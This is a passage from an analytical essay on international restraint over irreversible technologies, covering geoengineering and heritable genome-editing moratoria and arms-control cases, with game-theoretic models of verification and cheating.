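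In August 2023 Africa's environment ministers called for something stronger internationally, a global mechanism for the non-use of solar geoengineering. Academics had proposed a non-use agreement the year before, under which governments would refuse to deploy the technology, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or support it in international bodies. In Nairobi in February 2024, Switzerland proposed a UN expert group on solar geoengineering. African governments and several allies insisted on language about non-use, which other countries would not accept. Switzerland withdrew the proposal, leaving neither an expert group nor an agreement on non-use.

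### When delay is also irreversible

The main argument against this restraint is that climate change also does irreversible damage. A species that dies out because its habitat has become too warm does not come back when temperatures fall, and an ice sheet that has begun to collapse may continue to do so for centuries. If cooling the planet could prevent some of these losses, refusing to find out whether it works is also an irreversible choice. Hassan makes a moderate version of this argument. She accepts that solar geoengineering could disrupt ecosystems in unforeseeable ways, but wants governments to weigh that risk against the better-known harm of unchecked warming.

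The economics of option value partly supports her, because any climate damage avoided by acting early adds to the immediate gain from acting. A halt that blocks research also removes the main benefit of waiting, the chance to learn.

Opponents reply that research is not neutral. ETC Group says that polluting companies and countries love geoengineering because it gives them an excuse not to cut emissions. Research also gives scientists, patent holders and investors a stake in deployment, much as the recombinant DNA technique did. Small experiments can show how particles clump together or react with ozone, but they cannot answer the most important question, which is what a worldwide programme would do to the Indian monsoon. To distinguish that effect from normal variation in the weather, someone would have to spray on a large scale for years, which would amount to deployment.

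The last point is the strongest, but it also weakens the case for a ban. If small experiments settle little, then forbidding them offers little protection, and a government desperate during a run of lethal heatwaves would have to act on computer models and the record of past volcanoes. The fear that geoengineering would become an excuse not to cut emissions is reasonable but hard to test, because governments were slow to cut them for decades before geoengineering attracted serious money.

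The objection is stronger against the non-use proposal and the state bans than against paragraph 8(w), which lets small studies proceed. It is weakest against a halt on deployment, at least for solar geoengineering. Stratospheric particles would begin to cool the planet within months, so a government that waited ten years before deciding to spray would still get most of what it wanted, except for whatever was lost during the delay. It would need suitable aircraft, which take years to develop, but building them does not affect biodiversity and nobody has asked for a halt to it.

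Carbon removal works slowly, so it can't make up for a delay in the same way. If a method that could remove a billion tonnes a year starts a decade late, it will have removed ten billion tonnes less. The World Ocean Assessment predicts that research will improve knowledge of the marine methods over the coming decade. That is a reason to let the research continue and to reconsider a definition that puts making seawater more alkaline and dimming sunlight under the same rule.

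## Moratoria on heritable genome editing, 1997 to 2026

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants may inherit the change. As with geoengineering, no binding worldwide agreement forbids it. A European treaty has banned it since the 1990s, and many countries prohibit it in their own laws or guidelines. Groups of scientists have called for a global moratorium, but governments have never jointly adopted one. A Chinese scientist went ahead with heritable editing in 2018 and was imprisoned for it.

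### How embryo editing works and how it fails

Most attempts have used CRISPR-Cas9, an enzyme with a short piece of RNA that guides it to a matching stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts both strands, and the cell rejoins the ends. This repair often adds or removes a few letters of DNA, which can disable a gene. Researchers inject the enzyme and RNA into an egg or a newly fertilised embryo in a dish. If a doctor places the embryo in a womb, the child may carry the change in every cell, including those that become eggs or sperm.

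The enzyme sometimes cuts at other sites that resemble the target. These off-target changes may be harmless, or they may disable a gene that protects against cancer. Cuts at the intended site are also dangerous, because early human embryos are bad at repairing breaks through both strands of DNA. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Hasson, 2020) describes experiments in Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University in which edited embryos lost or rearranged long stretches of DNA. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports that earlier studies found missing or extra chromosomes, or parts of them, in up to half of all cells.

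Another common failure is mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells carry different versions of the DNA. By the day after fertilisation the embryo has copied its chromosomes, so the editor has to change four copies of a gene instead of two. If it changes each copy independently with a probability of 0.8, it will change all four in about 41 per cent of embryos (0.8 to the power of 4). In most of the rest, the first two cells will differ, and so may the tissues that grow from them.

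Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) gives the example of an edit to prevent liver disease that would fail if the liver grew from unedited cells. Clinics can test a few of an embryo's cells, but testing every cell would destroy the embryo.

### Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention

The oldest binding rule is in the Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine, which opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997 and took effect in December 1999. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and "only if its aim is not to introduce any modification" in the genome of descendants. Because the restriction applies to the aim, doctors can still give cancer treatments that happen to damage the DNA in a patient's sperm.

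About 30 countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, and its Article 13 has no end date. These countries must provide penalties for breaches, but no international body inspects clinics, and a country can leave on about three months' notice. In 1997 nobody could edit a human embryo precisely, so the countries gave up little, much like those that banned mining in Antarctica.

The convention does not define "embryo." As a compromise, Article 18 lets each country decide whether to allow research on embryos but forbids creating them for research. Britain, Germany, Russia and the United States did not sign the convention. The British government thought it too restrictive on embryo research, while German critics thought it too permissive.

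### The 2015 summit and the births in China

In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported the first editing of human embryos. They had chosen embryos that could not develop into children, but the news made the question of heritable editing urgent. That December the American academies of science and medicine, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, chaired the organising committee.

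The committee's statement called it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Germline Genome Editing*, the presidents of the host academies also offered to set up a continuing forum. The statement avoided the word "moratorium" and had no legal force. Still, leading scientific bodies from rival countries, including the Chinese academy, which is part of the state, had endorsed the same restraint.

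On 25 November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the public learned that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father carried the virus, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm. He Jiankui's own data suggested that one twin still had a working copy of the gene. A third child was born in 2019.

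A 2003 Chinese health ministry rule forbade clinics from implanting edited embryos, but it carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to gene editing, promising to obey domestic and international rules, according to Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream*.

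In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Moscow biologist, announced that he also wanted to implant edited embryos. That October the Russian health ministry called clinical use premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. China and Russia both acted without a treaty requiring them to.

### A date, a set of criteria or both

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called for a moratorium in the journal *Nature*. They wanted governments to declare publicly that they would allow no clinical use of heritable genome editing for about five years (Reints, 2019, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*). During that time countries would discuss an international framework, and afterwards each could choose its own rules, as long as it acted openly and consulted others. Laboratory research could continue if nobody transferred an embryo to a womb. The signatories included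 Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, several scientists from China, and Paul Berg, who had led the appeal for the recombinant DNA pause 45 years earlier.

*Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), a report by the National Academy of Medicine, the National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society, proposed criteria instead of a date. Under these criteria, nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. The first uses should be limited to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no other chance of having a healthy child genetically related to both parents. Jerabek and colleagues cite a further condition, that doctors should introduce only genetic variants that already occur naturally and are common. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which co-hosted the 2015 summit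 on gene editing, did not sponsor the report.

In May 2025, three bodies representing gene and cell therapy companies and scientists called for a ten-year global moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) quotes Bruce Levine, a cancer gene therapist, who said the tools to make heritable editing safe would not exist for "at least the next 10 years". The three bodies also wanted stronger legal bans, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials.

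| | 2019 call | 2020 pathway | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | About five years | No fixed length | Ten years |
| **What ends the halt** | The date | Proof that editing is reliable | The date, with further conditions in later statements |
| **What follows** | National choice after open consultation | A few tightly restricted medical uses | Not specified |
| **Who decides** | Each government | National regulators, with international scientific advice | Not specified |

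A fixed end date for a moratorium is easy to understand and gives governments a reason to meet, but it may have little to do with when the evidence becomes available. If governments had accepted the 2019 proposal, the fixed period would have ended around 2024, when editing was still unsafe. Criteria for ending a moratorium avoid that problem, but they can make approval seem like the expected outcome. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* criticizes scientific bodies for concentrating on a roadmap for moving forward.

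The 2025 proposal has since moved closer to an indefinite halt. That November the three bodies restated it in response to companies that wanted to edit embryos. *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, from the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), says that heritable editing must remain off-limits until there is strong governance, a compelling medical reason and safety data covering several generations. It asks for studies in primates over many years. Macaques take about four years to reach breeding age, so ten years would let researchers follow perhaps two generations. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, add that society must first reach a consensus on its use. The moratorium will in effect be a ban if even a minority can prevent that consensus.

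The three bodies also have a commercial interest. Their members sell treatments that edit cells in a patient's body without affecting descendants, and they say a scandal over edited babies could destroy public trust in the whole field. That gives them a reason to oversee their colleagues, but it might also make them slow to admit it if heritable editing became safe.

### The case against a moratorium

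Jennifer Doudna, who developed CRISPR editing with Charpentier, declined to sign the 2019 call. Reints quotes her saying that it was "a bit late to be calling for a moratorium" and that there might be better ways to stop people implanting edited embryos. He Jiankui's case supports her view, because he ignored a rule that already existed. China's criminal penalties have probably deterred imitators more than another declaration would have.

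He Jiankui had cited a 2017 report by the American academies as support for his plan. The report accepted trials in principle under strict conditions, and an ambitious scientist can persuade himself that he has met such conditions. He would have found it harder to read a public promise to allow no births for five years as permission.

A halt could also harm families by delaying a useful treatment, though very few couples need heritable editing to have a healthy child. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a 75 per cent chance of being free of the disease. The chance that four embryos are all affected is about 0.4 per cent (0.25⁴), so a clinic can usually find an unaffected one by testing. If both parents had the disease, every embryo would inherit it, and editing would be the only way for them to have an unaffected child of their own.

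Jerabek and colleagues point out that testing leaves some couples with too few healthy embryos for a good chance of a birth, and that editing might provide more. Demand may also grow because ordinary gene therapy has succeeded. Patients who would once have died young can now have children but may pass on the original mutation, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*. These are reasons to continue the research, but they would justify clinical use only if editing were safer than the alternatives, which it currently is not.

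### National laws and the reasons behind them

In 2019 Reints put the number of countries with laws directly or indirectly banning clinical use at around 30. The best survey, by Françoise Baylis and colleagues in 2020, covered 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions. Its number is higher partly because it covered guidelines and treaties as well as laws. It found no country that explicitly allowed heritable editing, and Wits University reported in November 2026 that this was still true. Some of the prohibitions are weak, including China's 2003 rule, which did not stop He Jiankui.

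The American ban is a clause in the annual budget law that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial in which doctors would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has to renew it every year, so it could lapse through inaction, unlike the Antarctic mining ban.

Countries with opposed views of the embryo have reached similar rules against starting a pregnancy with an edited one. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 protects embryos from researchers and makes it a crime to alter heritable DNA. Britain lets licensed scientists edit embryos and grow them for up to 14 days. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* reports one such study of early development, led from the University of Cambridge. Newcastle University (2026), where some of the work took place, stresses that using the technique to prevent inherited disease is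 currently illegal in Britain. China also allows embryo research but forbids implanting the embryos.

Campaigners and religious thinkers give different reasons for the same restraint:

- A letter in the New York Times (2026), by a fellow of the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center, argues that scientists could permanently alter human genes for generations.
- *Beyond Earth*, a review of biomedical research in Saudi Arabia, lists Islamic concerns about safety, necessity, dignity and lineage.
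- The Christian Institute's *‘Clamour to tinker with human germline must be resisted’* approvingly reports a warning from *The Guardian*, a left-leaning newspaper that it seldom agrees with.

A person who thinks an embryo has a right to life objects both to experiments on embryos and to starting a pregnancy with an edited one. Someone who regards an early embryo as a cluster of cells may welcome the experiments but still fear for any child born as a result. Both can support a rule against such pregnancies, so governments could agree on one without settling what an embryo is, just as the Antarctic Treaty left territorial claims unsettled. The Oviedo Convention and the 2019 call both left most of the dispute about research out of their central prohibition.

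This agreement may not last if editing becomes reliable. Governments that object mainly to the dangers of editing would then have less reason to continue the halt, but those that consider it an affront to human dignity would still object.

### The embryo results of 2026

On 1 June 2026 Egli's team released the preprint by Jerabek and colleagues, which described the use of a gentler method, base editing, in human embryos. A base editor cuts only one strand of DNA and chemically changes a single letter, in this case from A to G. According to *Article Watch, August 2026* (2026), the team worked on eggs and fertilised eggs that patients had donated for research.

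The researchers targeted one site in PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and another in HBG1 and HBG2, two similar genes for the form of haemoglobin that babies make before birth. Keeping HBG1 and HBG2 active in adults can relieve sickle cell disease. The researchers chose these sites because other scientists had already tested the RNA guides, not because either edit was a good candidate for treating embryos. The PCSK9 change is not known to occur naturally, so it would not meet the 2020 criteria.

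When the team injected the editor as a finished protein, 61 per cent of 77 cells from 13 embryos had the intended PCSK9 change in both copies of the gene. Another 23 per cent had it in one copy, and 16 per cent had no change. Eight of 25 embryos treated this way reached the later stages the team looked for. None of the 19 embryos that received RNA instructions for making the editor developed past the first few cell divisions, which suggests that the RNA itself harmed them.

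The team also compared the base editor with CRISPR-Cas9 at the same sites. They found 25 chromosome breaks at the targets in 23 cells from CRISPR-treated embryos, and none in 117 base-edited cells. But seven of the nine embryos they could check for mosaicism were mosaic. The guide for the haemoglobin genes also caused changes at 11 of 14 suspected off-target sites, with the most affected site altered in about 37 per cent of the DNA sequences read. The PCSK9 guide altered only one off-target site, less than 1 per cent of the time.

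*Nature* published the finished study on 9 September. It did find large deletions after base editing, though far less often than with CRISPR, according to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, which calls the method "not safe to use in the clinic". The earlier clean result was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If 2.5 per cent of cells were damaged, a sample of 117 independent cells would still show no damage about one time in twenty. Cells from the same embryo are not independent, which makes a clean sample more likely still.

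Egli's team also reported that in some experiments, editing before the first cell division made the same change in every cell. This is progress on mosaicism, but not enough, because unpredictable changes remained elsewhere in the DNA.

The studies also weaken the argument that a moratorium prevents scientists from learning. The halt applied only to pregnancy, so researchers could still study embryos in the laboratory and discover the dangers without creating a child who had to live with them. But embryos grown for a week cannot show effects later in life, and no amount of laboratory work will fully remove the risk to the first children born from edited embryos.

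### Companies, clinics and South Africa

The June preprint worried some scientists because commercial interest was already growing. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes fears that the United States was becoming more accepting of editing to enhance embryos. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler called the research exciting but wanted a temporary moratorium on heritable use.

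KTVU Fox 2's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* (2025) reports that Preventive, a company led by the CRISPR scientist Lucas Harrington, had raised about $30 million. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, told the station that the company would first need to do a great deal of research on embryos in dishes. Greely is more worried about rich individuals, who might read the Columbia results and set up a private laboratory (Wang 2026, *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑*, a Chinese news report).

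Cathy Tie, who co-founded another embryo-editing company, Manhattan Genomics, argues for embryo editing on the basis of cost. Some gene therapies cost up to $2 million per patient, while Tie claims that editing an embryo would cost little more than a normal round of IVF, at $15,000 to $20,000. Columbia News Service's *Two Gene Editing Opponents Found They Agreed on Almost Everything* reports that Tie also thinks public discussion should guide the technology. Tie's cost comparison leaves out the years of safety research a company would have to pay for. It also matters little to couples who can avoid the disease by testing embryos instead of editing them.

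Companies can also look for countries with weak rules. The closest precedent is three-person IVF, which combines the parents' DNA with a small amount from a donor egg. The United States prohibits it, but clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients, according to an investigation by the news site STAT, summarised by the Center for Genetics and Society in November 2026. Embryo editing requires more skill, but an edited embryo is just as easy to transfer abroad.

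Enforcement would be difficult even where the law is clear. An embryo edited to carry a common, natural variant, as the 2020 criteria recommend, could grow into a child whose DNA looked ordinary, so the safest edits would be among the hardest to detect. Investigators would probably have to compare the child's DNA with that of both parents. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) describes a proposal by Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson for enforceable rules with credible international oversight, but no such system exists.

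In South Africa, the prohibition on heritable editing became unclear without a vote to lift it. In 2024 the National Health Research Ethics Council issued guidelines that included a section on heritable editing, and some critics read this section as opening the way to the practice. The council withdrew it in 2025 after complaints from scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates. According to Wits University, the council says that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act authorises heritable editing as therapy. The act bans reproductive cloning, but lawyers disagree about whether the same section of the act also covers editing.

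A national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 began a wider consultation but reached no decision. Donrich Thaldar, a law professor, argued there that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should cover heritable editing, so the state would have to justify any restriction. If a court accepted that argument, the lack of a clear ban would favour people who wanted to edit embryos.

### Could an edit be reversed?

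Bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan, who opposed the European ban as early as 2017, now dispute the claim that heritable edits are permanent. They argue that emerging molecular methods of reversing an edit undermine the long-standing prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026). If they are right, there is a weaker case for treating heritable editing differently from other risky medicine.

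Reversing a single-letter DNA edit is plausible, because another type of base editor makes the opposite change to the one made by the editor Egli's team used. It could in principle restore the original letter. Scientists have also considered genetic changes with a built-in switch. In *Artificial Chromosomes and Flexible Germline Engineering*, Bess discusses putting new genes on an artificial chromosome and using a drug to turn genes on or off.

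Reversing an edit in a living person is much harder. An edit to an embryo can reach every cell, but gene therapy later in life reaches only some, so the change is usually irreversible for that person, as the German bioethics reference centre DRZE explains in *Reversibility of genome editing*. A drug that switched off an added gene might do better, but it could not undo what the gene had already done while the body was forming.

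Stopping the change from reaching the next generation might be easier. A person with one edited and one original copy of a gene passes the edit to about half of their embryos, so a clinic could select embryos without it. If both copies carry the edit, every embryo inherits it, and only a second edit could remove it, with its own risks of mosaicism and off-target changes.

In *You can't retract a designer baby*, Knoepfler (2016) raised a political objection to reversing an edit across a whole population, asking whether a government would force carriers not to have children if a harmful edit had already spread. Sykora and Caplan could reply that most carriers would freely choose treatment if it were safe and cheap. Many might, but carriers in each new generation would need access to a clinic and would have to agree to treatment.

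With present methods, a heritable edit is irreversible in practice. A reliable way to switch an edit off, tested in animals over several generations, would strengthen the case for a first trial, though it would not satisfy people who object to designing children at all. The children and grandchildren of the parents who chose the edit would have to undergo the procedures to reverse it.

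## What made agreement possible, tested against all the cases

Seven explanations recur in accounts of why rivals agreed to hold back from an irreversible step:

- The step had little immediate value for either side.
- Each side could see whether the other was cheating.
- Only a few governments or laboratories could take the step.
- Neither side had a lead to lose.
- The agreement drew a clear line between what it allowed and what it forbade.
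- Scientists on both sides belonged to a shared network.
- A shock had frightened both sides.

Each of these seven conditions is a plausible explanation for at least one success. The table scores all seven in fourteen cases, because a condition explains little if it was just as common when agreements failed. The scores are rough judgements, and hindsight may have influenced some of them. "Held" means that no breach of the central rule is known.

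| Case | Little value | Visible cheating | Few actors | No lead to lose | Clear line | Scientific network | Shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Held |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Held among members |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Held |
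| Limits on missile launchers, 1972 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Held |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Held |
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Held, barely tested |
| Antarctic mining, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Held |
| Geoengineering, 2010 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Non-binding, partly followed |
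| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No global agreement, births in 2018 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Collapsed in 1961 |
| Complete test ban, 1963 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No agreement |
| Ban on multiple warheads, 1970 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No agreement |
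| Biological weapons, 1972 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Secretly broken |

Four of the explanations fit the cases poorly. Shocks were about as common in the failures as in the successes. The Baruch Plan failed despite the shock of Hiroshima, and no shock preceded the Antarctic Treaty. Clear lines were also present in both successes and failures. A scientific network was essential to the recombinant DNA pause and useful in Antarctica, but the superpowers limited missile launchers without one. In most of the successes, only a few governments could take the step, but the same was true in four of the five failures. A small number of actors may still be necessary, because none of the three cases marked "no" for this condition produced full compliance.

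The other three explanations fit the cases better. None of the failures concerned a step that both sides thought nearly worthless. Cheating could be at least partly detected under every agreement that held, but it was not fully detectable in any of the failures. The Baruch Plan and the ban on multiple warheads both failed when one side was well ahead. The biologists are the exception to this last pattern, since some of those who signed the appeal for a pause were leaders in the field.

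The clearest comparison is between the full and partial test bans that three governments discussed in 1963, soon after the Cuban missile crisis and with the same scientific advice on both. They agreed to ban only the tests they could detect without inspectors. But the partial ban also required them to give up less, because they could go on improving their weapons underground. The missile agreements of 1972 help separate these two explanations. Both superpowers valued their launchers highly but agreed to limit them once satellites could count silos. They did not agree to limit warheads, which satellites could not see. High value therefore does not rule out agreement, though a freeze that leaves both sides with large arsenals requires them to give up less than a ban would.

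Rivals do not seem to have needed better relations to reach agreement. An analysis on the security website War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer geopolitical periods. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, thinks that political upheaval can even help. A government that is sure its rival will cheat doesn't bother to negotiate, but if changes in the rival's domestic politics make it less sure, a deal with strict inspection becomes worth trying. This explanation fits the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise in Moscow. The launcher limits of 1972 fit less well, since Nixon and Brezhnev were both firmly in power, and Vaynman accepts that agreements also occur in stable times.

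### What inspectors see

Fear of hidden cheating can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides, even though a government can make its compliance visible by letting inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this by a trade-off. Inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another might respond by attacking it or arming too. Inspection has to be good enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose a 60 per cent chance of detection each year is enough to deter cheating. If inspectors could reach 80 per cent before learning anything dangerous, the two states could settle on any level between 60 and 80. If inspectors would have located every missile base by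 the time they reached 40 per cent, no level would satisfy both states. A state's own satellites and spies avoid this problem when they are good enough, because the state can use them without anyone's permission.

Iraq is the most persuasive example, because it was hiding much less than it seemed to be. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to the security office that protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. In recordings of his meetings later captured by American forces, officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and they invaded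 in 2003.

The trade-off also helps explain which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a government could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and switch civilian factories to military production. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

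Negotiators can sometimes find ways to verify a ban without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. American negotiators devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

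The trade-off between inspection and secrecy hardly existed in Antarctica, because polar stations held few military secrets. It was severe in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty was possible only because both sides were willing to do without inspectors there.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They scored 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the civilian economy rely on them. When the uses look alike, a rival needs inspectors, but they will see too much if the technology is widely used. Arms control almost never succeeded where both problems were present, and the main exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no way of checking compliance.

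Space moved into this difficult category. In the 1960s, there were few kinds of satellite, and American analysts could usually tell what each was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of forbidden weapons.

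The two studies disagree about the missile agreements. Coe and Vaynman argue that a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 and the launcher limits succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the missiles themselves had changed. In the early 1960s Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but by 1971 the missiles sat in silos and looked quite different from above. Both changes made cheating easier to detect, so the disagreement weakens the general point only slightly.

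A more serious difficulty is that governments can use verification as an excuse, as Raymond Garthoff accused Washington of doing over multiple warheads. A government that says it would disarm if it could check on its rival may just want to keep the weapon. Iraq is good evidence because that explanation does not fit its case.

### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth combine several of the explanations in a simpler scheme. An agreement has to be desirable, which depends on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. It also has to be feasible, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can follow it and check on each other, and how many of them have to take part.

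The contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons shows that horror alone is not enough to make states give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but they are so useful that the states that have them mostly keep them. Chemical weapons are also useful, since they force enemy soldiers to fight in clumsy masks, but they seldom decide a battle and an enemy can reply in kind, so most states have refrained from using them in war. Chemical weapons are thus a good counterexample to the claim that governments give up only useless weapons.

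Scharre and Lamberth give more weight to clear rules than the table does. The difference may come from the choice of cases, since hardly any of the fourteen had a very vague rule. Their best example is the rule, accepted by governments for decades, that submarines should warn merchant ships before sinking them and look after the crews. Obeying it safely was impossible because a submarine on the surface was easy to ram or shoot, and the rule broke down in both world wars. A rule against poison gas was easier to follow because it had no such conditions. The 1977 treaty on environmental warfare is vague and has survived, but nobody has had much reason to break it.

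An agreement between two rivals can become less attractive to both over time if a third country catches up. The 1987 missile treaty bound only Washington and Moscow, and both worried about Chinese missiles that it did not cover. In 2001 the United States announced that it would leave the 1972 treaty on missile defences because of North Korea and Iran.

Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to have made little difference. Governments have broken treaties in wartime and kept informal promises for decades. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of a rival's response restrains governments more than the law does.

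### When cheating pays

How well that fear deters cheating depends on how soon the rival would notice. Suppose two rivals decide in every round whether to keep an agreement. Each gains 3 a round if both keep it and 1 if both race. A side that secretly cheats gains 5 a round until its rival finds out, after which both race. Each side values a gain in the next round at 0.9 times the same gain now.

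Holding back for ever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30, and racing for ever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the rival discovers the cheating after one round, the cheat gets 5 now and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the race that follows, or 14 in all. Cheating that stays hidden for *n* rounds is worth:

5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ = 50 − 40 × 0.9ⁿ

| Rounds before discovery | Value of cheating | Value of restraint |
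|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 30 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 30 |
| Never discovered | 50.0 | 30 |

Slow detection can still deter cheating, which becomes the better choice only if it can stay hidden for at least seven rounds. If the rival has the same chance of discovering the cheating in each round, a chance of just over one in nine is enough to make restraint the better choice. But if both sides were so impatient that they valued the next round less than half as much as the present one, cheating would be the better choice even if it were discovered after one round.

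If each round lasts a year, a navy in the 1920s could hardly have hidden a battleship long enough to benefit from cheating. The Soviet biological weapons programme expanded in the early 1970s, and Western governments did not learn its true size until 1989, which on these figures is more than twice the time needed to benefit.

The result changes if cheating successfully once wins permanently. The winner then collects 5 in every round for ever, which is worth 50, and the loser can no longer punish it. If a cheating player has a probability *p* of winning outright in the first round, and its rival otherwise catches it at once, cheating is worth 50*p* + 14(1 − *p*). This is more than 30 whenever *p* is above about 44 per cent.

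In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals can reach a deal no matter how decisive the weapon is, as long as each could see the other's forbidden work as soon as it began and the inspections are not dangerous in themselves. Cheating would then only return both sides to the race they would have had without an agreement. Such a deal requires detecting cheating before it succeeds, which is much harder than detecting it within six years.

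Rivals find restraint easier when a technology might also ruin the side that builds it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a contest in which a side loses 1 by building a weapon. If either side builds, there is an even chance that both lose 10; otherwise, a side that built alone takes 10 from its rival. Building alone is then worth −1 on average, so a side does better to hold back if its rival does. If the rival builds, holding back is worth −10 and building −6, so building is better. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, compares this kind of contest to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter will cooperate if the others do. Carlsmith adds that a player who does not believe in the danger will go ahead regardless.

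Among the historical cases, the recombinant DNA pause comes closest to this, because an escaped microbe might have infected the scientists who made it. Fallout also harmed the countries that produced it, but each test did only a little damage at home, and governments kept testing in the open air for years.

### Did the rivals want to keep their options open?

Another possible explanation is option value, meaning that each side held back because it expected to learn more and wanted to be free to choose later. If so, rivals should have agreed most readily when a mistake would have been hardest to undo, and they should have arranged to learn more while they waited.

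The scientists' agreements fit this explanation fairly well, since the recombinant DNA pause and the 2015 statement on heritable genome editing both called for a halt until more was known. The 2010 decision on geoengineering did the same.

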